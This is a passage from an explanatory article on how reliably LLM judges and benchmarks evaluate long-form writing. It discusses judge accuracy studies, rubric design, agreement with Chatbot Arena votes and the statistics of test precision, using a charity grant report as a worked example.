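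The study tested judges in four settings: with no aid, with a rubric, with a reference such as a correct answer or an expert's report, and with both. The table leaves out creative writing, which has no suitable references, so that all four columns cover the same tasks.

| Judge | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 64.3% |
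| GLM-5.1 | 61.2% | 62.1% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.4% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.5% | 55.2% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 47.4% | 49.0% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0% | 52.5% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 41.7% | 47.4% | 55.5% |

No judge came close to matching the experts consistently, and reasoning before judging made Qwen3-32B less accurate overall. The study didn't test any Claude or Gemini models, or OpenAI's latest models, so the best current judges may do better.

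References appear to help most, raising average accuracy from 52.6% to 58.7%, while rubrics raise it to 55.4%. But results vary widely between tasks. The next table averages the eight rows above for each task and adds creative writing.

| What the judge assesses | Average tokens | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in plain text | 18,013 | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
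| Research reports with layout and figures | 10,131 | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 28,758 | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| Content of scientific surveys | 28,758 | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 4,764 | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Correctness of a final answer | 3,053 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |

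About three-quarters of the gain from references comes from one task, judging whether a final answer is correct, where the reference contains the right answer. On the other five tasks that had references, rubrics helped slightly more: average accuracy was 55.5% with rubrics and 54.1% with references.

Rubrics were most useful for plain-text research reports, where they improved every judge, but they made every judge worse at assessing the content of scientific surveys and the insight in medical reviews. This may be because a rubric can describe good organisation quite fully, while recognising an important medical finding takes knowledge the rubric doesn't supply. A judge may then give too much weight to points that are easy to check.

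Giving judges both aids sometimes worked worse than giving them either one alone. Input limits may partly explain the drop for survey structure. Each of these tasks includes four surveys, some of them around 47,000 tokens long, and the researchers counted it as an error when the material exceeded a judge's limit.

### Why some accuracies fall below half

LongJudgeBench's treatment of ties partly explains why an accuracy of 37% looks worse than guessing. When a judge scores texts one at a time, the researchers turn its scores into pairwise comparisons. A comparison counts as correct only if it matches the experts' verdict exactly, including any tie.

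Suppose experts give four reports 80, 70, 60 and 50 points, and a judge gives them 8, 8, 7 and 7. The judge never puts a worse report above a better one, but it ties two of the six pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%. If it gave all four reports an 8, its accuracy would be zero. A judge could therefore gain accuracy by using decimals, if the decimals carried some information. Random guessing yields 50% only if neither the judge nor the experts declare ties.

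Rank correlation helps to separate ties from real mistakes. On plain-text research reports, GPT-4o-mini with no aid had an accuracy of only 38.3%, but its scores correlated positively with the experts' (0.28), so it tended to order the reports correctly when it distinguished between them. On the content of scientific surveys, with a reference, its accuracy was 17.1% and the correlation was −0.57, so it mostly ranked the surveys in reverse.

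The order of the texts also affected the judges' verdicts. When the researchers swapped the two texts in each creative writing pair, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its earlier verdict 78.7% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 only 10.6%. Kimi's verdicts were more consistent, but their accuracy on these pairs was only 55.9%.

Longer texts were not always harder to judge. Among four of the stronger judges, accuracy generally fell with length for the formatted research reports, the scientific surveys and the correctness task. For plain-text reports, accuracy peaked in the second-shortest quarter of the texts, and for medical reviews it showed no clear pattern. Longer texts may also differ in subject or quality, so the declines don't prove that length made judging harder.

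The content of a long text can mislead a judge more than its length does. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The reply was about 12,000 tokens long and consisted mostly of general software instructions, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. General leniency could explain part of the gap, but the judge evidently treated broad coverage as an answer to the question.

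### Planted errors and labels from other models

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests judges and reward models on replies that average about 3,000 tokens. For most requests, the model must rate one good reply above three worse ones, which guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. For mathematics, there is only one worse reply.

Skywork-Reward-V2, a small reward model that outputs only a number, scored highest at 74.9, barely ahead of GPT-4.1 at 74.6 and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4. GPT-4o scored 60.9 when it chose the best reply from the group but only 41.1 when it graded each reply separately, because it often gave two replies the same grade, which Huang and colleagues count as an error.

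*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* objects that model judges produced most of the labels in Long-form RewardBench. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each request and scored the replies against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen reply was better than the other three. Only the mathematics labels come from checking answers. On other tasks, a high score may therefore show agreement with GPT-4o and Gemini, including on their mistakes, and a judge with better taste could score lower for disagreeing with them.

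This is a serious objection, although the labels don't simply reflect GPT-4o's own preferences. When GPT-4o chose the best reply without the criteria, it matched the labels it had helped create only 46.5% to 59.6% of the time, depending on the kind of request. The criteria, Gemini's check or both must have changed many verdicts, but without human labels we can't tell whether the changes were improvements.

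Huang and colleagues avoid the problem in a separate experiment by planting the errors themselves. They had Gemini 2.5 write replies of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens to 100 requests, then inserted one false or harmful statement per 1,000 tokens. Each reply was paired with a version that had true or harmless statements in the same places, so it was clear which was better.

GPT-4o became less accurate as replies got longer, even though longer replies contained more errors to find. It also detected errors in the middle less often than those near the beginning or end. An older Skywork reward model handled long replies better but did best when the errors were near the end. The detailed test covers only these two models, and newer judges may detect errors more evenly across long texts. Still, it shows that a judge that is accurate on short replies may be less accurate on long ones. If the charity's report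 gives the wrong income figure on page six of twelve, a judge like GPT-4o is more likely to miss it than on page one.

### Matters of taste and missed points

Judges also struggle when texts contain no obvious errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. It excludes texts with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or clear violations of the request, and pairs that differ greatly in length. Trained annotators graded the remaining texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. A pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text.

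Fourteen model judges agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average. Some did clearly better than chance, although the paper describes the average as indistinguishable from it. In English, Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, and 1,200 pairs are enough to rule out luck. Of the three reward models that reason before deciding, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The other two scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, although the abstract gives 81.8% as the result for all three.

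Accuracy also depended on the genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.0% of English poetry pairs but only 34.8% of script pairs. The published percentages imply about 25 pairs in each genre, so the difference for a single judge could be partly chance. But 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the scripts. The judges may have similar preferences in scripts that differ from the annotators', or the few pairs may be unusual. There were only four English annotators, so it's also unclear how widely other readers would share their preferences.

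Taste matters much less in *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026), which tests judges on factual questions. It has 7,323 pairs of paragraph-length answers to questions from exams and an online forum. For each pair, the judge also receives a reference answer that experts have checked for all the key points, and must choose the more accurate and complete answer or declare a tie.

People with doctorates made the right choice 79.9% of the time. The best model judge in the main comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, chose correctly 60.9% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 62.5% of the time in a later one. In most of the errors Fan and colleagues examined, the judge failed to identify the key points or to penalise irrelevant or false information. Model judges also hardly ever recognised ties. When people considered two English answers equally good, GPT-4o agreed only 9.2% of the time, the best result of seven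 models.

These two failures probably need different remedies. LFQA-E's annotators picked out the key facts in the reference and looked for them in each answer, and a rubric could make a judge do the same. But a list of facts would not settle which of two poems is more moving. On the creative pairs in LongJudgeBench, which come from WritingPreferenceBench, adding a rubric left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 57.8%.

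### Does splitting up quality make grading reliable?

Rubrics should produce reliable and meaningful grades if the criteria cover everything that matters, a judge can decide each one separately, and the total reflects the quality of the whole text.

Rubrics are rarely complete. They tend to list what a text should contain, and it's much harder to list everything it shouldn't. GAMUT deducts points when a text contradicts a fact on its list, but neither it nor the legal benchmark by Drozdov and colleagues deducts points for irrelevant text. The annotators in LFQA-E could disregard text that didn't help to answer the question. Rubrics also can't cover every strength, such as an original metaphor or an explanation nobody else thought of.

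There is better evidence that model judges can decide criteria one at a time. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts and several models checked replies to 101 tasks against expert criteria. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.605 versus 0.589). The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for an expert on these tasks, but even the experts often disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion.

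Random mistakes matter less when there are many criteria. If a judge gets 10% of 15 equally weighted checks wrong, independently each time, the random error in one text's score is typically about eight points. Averaged over GAMUT's 1,813 questions, it would shrink to about 0.2 points. Leniency and favouritism don't average out. *ProfBench* found that judges favoured replies from certain companies' models even with expert criteria, and proposed ways to reduce this bias.

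Some criteria also depend on the whole text, so splitting the grade into criteria doesn't reduce how much the judge has to read. To decide whether an income figure is the same throughout a report, the judge has to find every mention of it, and the planted-error test suggests that judges can overlook mentions in the middle.

The weakest assumption in rubric grading is that the total score reflects the quality of the whole text. Suppose one charity's annual report scores 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 on five criteria, with the 1 given for a wrong income figure, while another scores 7 on all five. WritingBench averages the criteria equally, so the faulty report would win by 7.4 to 7.0, although the charity couldn't publish it. Weights such as GAMUT's, which give essential facts most of the score, reduce this problem but don't remove it. The legal benchmark removes it by requiring an answer to meet every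 criterion, but an answer that misses one minor point then scores the same as one that misses them all.

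## What agreement with human votes shows

The makers of open chat benchmarks need some evidence that a higher score means a more useful model. They usually find it by comparing their rankings with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. Their argument runs like this:

1. Votes on Chatbot Arena reflect what users want, because real users type the requests and choose the reply they prefer.
2. The benchmark ranks models almost exactly as the votes do.
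3. So the benchmark measures what users want, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

A judge can get many single comparisons wrong and still rank models correctly, as long as its mistakes cancel out over hundreds of requests. Dubois and colleagues call the human votes a "silver standard" and accept that voters may notice surface features more than factual accuracy. But Arena was the largest public source of human verdicts on chatbots, and collecting live votes on every version of a model in development would cost too much.

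### The published correlations

Benchmark makers measure agreement in several ways. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and 1 is a perfect fit. Spearman's rank correlation does the same with the models' ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.8 means they agree on 90% of pairs.

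Across 38 models, length control raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues' own test gave a p-value of 0.07 for the increase, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Lin and colleagues compared scores on WildBench and other benchmarks with Arena's ratings for hard English requests. They did this for the 14 models that had a score on every measure, and again for the top six of those models.

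| Measure | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Average reply length | 0.472 | 0.554 | 0.376 |

WildBench's headline figure of 0.98 comes from the first column. With only six models, that figure is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.86 to almost 1, and Arena-Hard's 0.91 with one from under 0.4 to 0.99. We therefore can't tell from the table which benchmark agrees best with the votes.

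On these 14 models, length control lowered AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena ratings from 0.960 to 0.924, but it raised the correlation on the 38 models that Dubois and colleagues tested. The two studies used different models and different Arena ratings, and either difference could explain the opposite results.

### Why widely spaced models make agreement easy

The 14 models range from Gemma 2B, with an Arena rating of 980, to GPT-4 Turbo, with 1251. With a gap that large, voters should prefer GPT-4 Turbo about 83% of the time, so almost any sensible test would rank it above Gemma 2B. Even the "top six" vary in strength. They appear to be the six models with the highest Arena ratings, from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 3 8B, because the published scores for those six reproduce the 0.984.

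Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models that fall into five groups of four, with large differences in strength between the groups. The benchmark gets the order of the groups right but shuffles the four models inside each group at random. Its Spearman correlation with the true ranking will still average 0.96, although it can't help anyone choose between two models in the same group.

WildBench's results show some of this pattern. A Kendall's tau of 0.912 over 14 models means that WB-Reward put four of the 91 pairs in the wrong order. Three of those four errors fall among the eight pairs whose Arena ratings differ by less than 20 points, and only one among the other 83. One of the close pairs was Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, a choice that developers really faced in 2024. (Some of these errors may be Arena's, since its ratings are also uncertain by several points.)

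*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) also found, across dozens of benchmarks, that agreement was lower among models with neighbouring ranks than among models drawn at random. The benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three. Kendall's tau between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were compared. In an appendix on how large a benchmark must be, *STRABLE* (2026) shows mathematically that as two benchmarks grow, the speed at which their rankings converge depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart.

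Tests of quite different things also often correlate highly. In one of Perlitz and colleagues' comparisons, the tau with Arena was 0.82 for AlpacaEval and still 0.76 for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a tau of 0.80 between IFEval, which uses a program to check mostly formatting instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests how well models understand emotions. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so a new benchmark is likely to have a fairly high correlation with Arena whatever it measures.

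### Right rankings from wrong verdicts

Benchmark makers check the overall ranking of models. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, checked individual verdicts. They used four datasets in which people had picked the better of two replies. They then had model judges choose, using either the instructions from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or WildBench, or a plain prompt asking which reply is better. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people.

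| Judging instructions | 25 open models, all datasets | GPT-4o, all datasets | GPT-4o, MT-Bench replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66.2% | 85.7% | 79.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 64.8% | 83.0% | 83.2% |
| WildBench | 64.0% | 82.2% | 84.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 59.4% | 81.1% | 83.7% |

On average, none of the benchmarks' instructions beat the plain prompt, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the instructions' elaborate design doesn't make single verdicts more accurate. That seems right overall, but GPT-4o did somewhat better with the benchmarks' instructions on the MT-Bench replies, which most resemble what the benchmarks contain. With only 200 pairs of those replies, the advantage may be due to chance. Replies in all four datasets averaged under 200 words, so the study provides no evidence about long texts.

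An accuracy of 82% is enough to rank models if the errors are random. For example, if people prefer model A to model B on 60% of requests and the judge reverses 18% of the verdicts at random, model A still wins on about 56% of requests.

*Correct Looks Better*, by Remeli and Hardt, provides the best evidence for this defence. They had model judges compare answers from 10 to 27 models on five tests with answer keys, then compared the resulting rankings with the models' accuracy. Kendall's tau was above 0.79 on every test, and correcting for style made little difference. In about 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judges had only superficial cues. Rankings based on those comparisons alone still had a tau of 0.68. Better models evidently also write better-looking answers, at least on questions with right and wrong answers.

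In *Style Outweighs Substance*, however, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. The two findings may be compatible, because Feuer and colleagues were interested in methods of training models on preferences, and models that differ mainly in such training may differ more in style than in knowledge.

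Correlation with human votes is bad at exposing errors that always go in the same direction. For example, judges seem to mark down clarifying questions, but most models rarely ask them. If every model in a comparison rarely asks, the penalty affects them all about equally and the ranking still matches the votes. The error affects the ranking only when someone builds a model that asks when it should. By then the benchmark has a published correlation of 0.98, so the developer will probably trust the score.

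### Whose preferences the votes add up

Arena's voters have a big advantage over a model judge on underspecified requests, because they know facts that the requests omit. A visitor who asks for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, for example, knows their budget and whether they are bringing children, and votes accordingly.

Arena pools the votes into one rating. Suppose 55% of visitors want brief advice and 45% want detail, and one model is always brief while the other is always detailed. The brief model will win 55% of the votes and lead by about 35 rating points. It would have the same lead if every visitor had the same taste and found its replies better 55% of the time. The rating can't distinguish these cases, even though only the first calls for recommending a different model to each group. The individual judgements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 showed that real disagreement is common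 enough for this to matter.

For underspecified requests, the votes reflect an average of users' preferences, weighted by who happens to visit the site and what they type, rather than one shared standard. That average is useful to a company that must serve everyone with one model, but much less useful to someone who knows what they want.

### What voters notice

A vote doesn't record how much of each reply the voter read. This hardly matters for short replies, but two 4,000-word reports would take over half an hour to read at an ordinary pace, and probably few unpaid visitors read both in full.

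Indirect evidence suggests that human votes can favor qualities other than accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and model judges deliberately flawed answers to rate. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, came close to the top of Arena's ranking. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, and to Claude's more frequent refusals.

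LMSYS, which ran Arena at the time, responded by introducing style control. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: a reply's length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The model then estimates how voters would have chosen between replies of the same style, much as length-controlled AlpacaEval does for length. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. In the adjusted ranking, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

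In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and to how positive a reply sounds. LMArena warns that these analyses are observational, and that a positive tone may go together with better answers. Layout may too, since headings help readers find things in a long report.

The correlations of 0.98 with Arena for AlpacaEval and WildBench both predate style control, so they measure agreement with votes that still reflect voters' preferences about length and layout. Some of that agreement may well come from voters and the judge both favoring long, tidy replies. This shared preference can't explain all of it, because average reply length alone had a Pearson correlation of only 0.55 with Arena's ratings.

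### Choosing what the voters see

The votes also depend on which models companies submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena contests and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, but LMArena itself has mentioned more than 300 pre-release tests.

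Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is what chance would produce, but a company that published the higher rating would still gain from it. With 27 identical versions and that margin, the best rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

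Fresh votes on the chosen version would remove this luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Meta went further in tailoring its entry to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that its experimental Llama 4 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced a change in its own policies.

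Training on data from Arena also improves a model's results on benchmarks built from it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena-Hard takes its requests from Arena, so a company that trains for one will probably improve on both. The two rankings can then continue to agree while both become less reliable for predicting how models do elsewhere.

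### From the overall ranking to one kind of task

A benchmark whose overall ranking agrees perfectly with human votes could still rank models wrongly on a particular task, such as long writing. One example of the problem involves a version of Llama 3 8B trained with SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favour the better of two replies.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with SimPO | Llama 3 70B |
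|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 22.9 | 44.7 | 34.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 33.8 | 41.1 |
| WB-Reward | −14.6 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| WB-Score | 45.7 | 53.9 | 60.4 |

SimPO improved the small model's score on every measure. The model also outscored Llama 3 70B, which is almost nine times its size, on AlpacaEval but not on the other measures. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to AlpacaEval's selection of tasks and its judging prompt. WildBench's results by category support the first explanation, because AlpacaEval consists mostly of requests for information, and on WildBench the SimPO model was about as good as Llama 3 70B at finding information and at creative tasks but worse overall.

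The SimPO model had no Arena rating, so Arena votes can't settle the disagreement between the two benchmarks. The model was therefore not among the 14 in Lin and colleagues' comparison, and the disagreement, though striking, had no effect on either benchmark's correlation with the votes. Both overall rankings would also mislead someone choosing a model for creative writing, since the two models were roughly level at it.

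Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *From Rankings to Insights*, argue that trying to reproduce Arena's ranking is a mistake. They say that benchmark makers who try to match a ranking with few requests concentrate on mainstream tasks, leave out unusual ones and report only a total score. Their alternative, Feedbacker, has 3,343 requests with more than 2,000 detailed labels. In their tests, a GPT-4o version ranked sixth of 17 models overall but first on XML, a format for structured data.

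The XML result is weaker than it looks. With 17 models and 2,000 small categories, some model will come first somewhere by luck. The researchers guarantee only 19 requests per label. They consider this enough because repeated samples of that size ranked the 17 models consistently, with a Spearman correlation above 0.9, but models that are far apart in strength are easy to rank consistently. When they drew 19 requests at a time to compare pairs of similar models, the ordinary win rate picked the same winner as the full set only 53%, 71% and 49% of the time. Their own scoring method agreed with the full set 82% to 89% of the time, so it still picked a different winner in 11% to 18% of samples.

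Their main criticism still holds, especially for long writing. If 3% of WildBench's tasks asked for long texts, and a model went from slightly better than the baselines to much worse on all of them, its WB-Reward would fall by 4.5 points. The scores of the 14 compared models span 109 points, so the correlation with Arena would barely change.

Zhou and Shbita (2026) similarly argue in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* that tests of complicated instructions can rank models, but that a single score mixes different kinds of failure and gives developers little idea what to fix. In their diagram-generation tests, one prompt change raised Llama 3.1 8B's logic score from 68 to 81 but lowered its combined score. On ComplexBench, a test with many instructions per request, the same judge's scores for the same replies also varied by up to 2% between runs. That variation can change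 the order of two models with close scores, though it hardly matters when one leads by 20 points.

### Why new benchmarks still need an outside check

Benchmark makers can reasonably defend checking their results against votes from real users. A test of long writing can have exact word counts and detailed rubrics and give the same result on every run, but none of this shows that readers would prefer the texts with higher scores. LongWriter-Zero, for example, reached its length targets with pages of repetition. Without an outside standard, benchmark makers have only their own opinion that the requirements matter, and user votes are better evidence than that opinion.

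Disagreement with the votes can also reveal a problem with a benchmark. If a new benchmark placed Gemma 2B above GPT-4 Turbo, its makers would know to look for a mistake. High agreement rules out failures like that one. Checking for it is worthwhile and takes little work when Arena has already collected the votes.

The comparison could be much stricter than it usually is. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models, combining several reference benchmarks into one, and reporting agreement separately for models close in rank. These steps, together with a better way of deciding what counts as high agreement, cut the variation in their results by about two-thirds. To support a claim about long writing, the votes would also have to come from people who had asked for long texts and read them.

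*BenchBrowser* (2026) introduces a search tool that retrieves test items relevant to a use someone describes, so they can check whether a benchmark covers it. A charity that wants help with a 4,000-word annual report would find few comparable requests in AlpacaEval, even if its overall ranking closely matches human votes.

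## Designing a reliable test of long-form instruction following

To find out which model would write its reports best, the charity would need a test made of requests like its own. Suppose it spent a £40,000 grant on a reading project in four primary schools and must now write the funder a 3,000-word report. A designer can turn that task into a test item, then do the same with a few hundred other requests.

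### One request from start to finish

The designer first specifies the context. The reader is Maria Osei, a grants manager at the foundation who has never taught and will decide whether to renew the funding. A two-page fact sheet gives the budget, the number of pupils, their reading scores and the reason one school left in March. A model could draft these details, as in contextualized evaluation, but someone who has written grant reports should check them because the later verdicts depend on them.

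The next step is to list the requirements and decide how to check each one.

| Requirement | Checked by |
|---|---|
| 2,700 to 3,300 words | program |
| Six named sections in the given order | program |
| No section over 800 words | program |
| A budget table that adds up to £40,000 | program |
| The same number of pupils throughout | judge |
| An example from each of the four schools | judge |
| The reason one school left | judge |
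| No figures that the fact sheet doesn't support | judge |
| An explanation of every teaching term | judge |
| A request for £25,000 for a second year | judge |

The request states all ten, so the test measures whether a model follows instructions and doesn't depend on guessing. Zhou and Shbita also recommend using programs to check properties that have a definite answer and a model judge to answer narrow questions. For a question such as "Does the report explain 'phonics' where the word first appears?", the judge can quote the relevant sentence so a person can check the verdict quickly.

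A useless text can still pass some checks. Zhou and Shbita used IFEval, the test of mostly formatting instructions, to score a fake model that always printed a fixed string such as "AAA". It got 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a real but very old model. "AAA" would also meet four of the grant report's ten requirements, because it has no long sections, inconsistent pupil numbers, unsupported figures or unexplained terms. The designer can prevent this by counting those four requirements only when the report contains all six sections, each with a minimum amount of text.

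The test also needs a rule for models that ask a question before writing. Since this request is complete, a simulated user replies "Please go ahead with what you have", and the test grades the report that follows. It records the question without deducting points. An incomplete version of the request leaves out the reader and the £25,000. In that version, the simulated user answers only what the model asks, and tells it to use its judgement if the fact sheet has no answer. Both versions have the same ten requirements, so the difference in scores shows how much the missing facts lower a model's score.

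Zhou and Shbita cite a study in which rephrasing or reordering instructions lowered IFEval scores by up to 61.8%. Writing each request in two or three ways would show whether a model's score depends on the phrasing.

Before the full run, the designer should try the checks on a few reports, because rubrics are often less clear than they look. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe a case from the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Models wrote laboratory plans, many over 3,000 tokens long, for genetically modifying a petunia. When experts re-graded a small sample of the plans that the model judge had called feasible, they downgraded more than 70%. The rubric required each plan to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, but the judge often accepted a generic vector.

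The experts and the judge had the same rubric, so the designers had to decide whether naming the vector mattered and rewrite the rule to match. On the grant report, a judge might accept "about 200 pupils" when the fact sheet gives 212, so the rubric should specify whether rounding is acceptable.

These trial reports shouldn't count towards the final results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report scores on another. Otherwise they may tune the test to its particular items.

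### How precise the score is

Suppose the finished test has 300 requests with ten requirements each, and a model meets 60% of the 3,000 requirements. If all the checks were independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, would be:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 3,000) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 1.8 points either way.

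But checks on the same report aren't independent. A model that stops after 900 words will probably miss several sections, two of the schools and the funding request all at once. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance, the square of the standard error:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of checks per text, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two checks on the same text. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the margin stays the same. If ρ is 1, the design effect is m, because m checks that always agree give no more information than one. With ten checks and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The margin is multiplied by the square root of that, about 1.92, so it grows from 1.8 points to 3.4, and the 3,000 checks give only as much information as about 811 independent ones.

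The 0.3 is an assumption, but evaluators can get the right margin without knowing ρ by working out the share of requirements each report meets and calculating the standard error from those 300 shares. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula that also covers groups of different sizes. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one, which implies a design effect of about 9.

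Correlation between checks also affects how a designer should allocate a fixed number of them. The table shows three ways to arrange 3,000 checks, all with the same pass rate and correlation.

| Requests | Requirements per request | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5 | 2.6 points |
| 300 | 10 | 3.4 points |
| 150 | 20 | 4.5 points |

Adding requests improves a test's precision much more than lengthening its rubrics, which has little effect. Even with unlimited requirements in its rubrics, a test with 300 requests would have a margin of error of 3.0 points. Longer rubrics can still be worthwhile because they cover more of what the reader needs.

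All these margins treat the 300 requests as a sample from a larger population, such as all the grant reports that charities might request. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report by the US standards agency NIST, calls a model's performance on this population "generalized accuracy" and its performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy". The margin for benchmark accuracy is smaller because it leaves out the luck in choosing the questions. Someone choosing a model for new reports needs generalized accuracy, and its margin is valid only if the 300 requests resemble the new ones.

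Comparisons between models should use the same requests. Models tend to score low on the same requests, so Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each request and analysing the differences. If two models each have a margin of error of 3.4 points and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, this method gives a margin of 3.4 points for the difference, compared with 4.8 points if the scores are treated as unrelated, and it requires no extra data.

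A test with that margin would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.8 points. Detecting a 3-point difference equally often would take about 775 requests. Even with 413 questions, the legal research benchmark of Drozdov and colleagues found a significant difference in only two of the 12 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. The top model, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of questions and GPT-5.5 on 40.0%. Claude alone was fully correct on 52 questions and GPT-5.5 alone on 39, a split that chance could easily produce.

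### How judge errors shrink differences

The calculations so far assume that every check is correct. A model judge makes two kinds of error, failing requirements that a report meets and passing ones that it doesn't. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these errors change the score:

judged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

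Sensitivity is the share of good items the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad items it fails. Suppose these are 90% and 80%. A model that truly meets 60% of the judged requirements then scores 0.9 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 62%, and one that meets 50% scores 55%, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7.

These error rates are realistic. Drozdov and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.4, with the majority verdict of three attorneys on 341 rubric items. Their published figures imply that the judge passed about 90% of the items the attorneys passed and failed about 83% of those they failed. Its overall pass rate was 66.3%, close to the attorneys' 67.7%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. They would not cancel for much stronger or weaker models. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% gives the right average only when the true pass rate is about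 67%. It overestimates lower rates and underestimates higher ones.

Reversing the formula corrects the score:

estimated true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the model with a judged rate of 62%, this gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.6, the true rate. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

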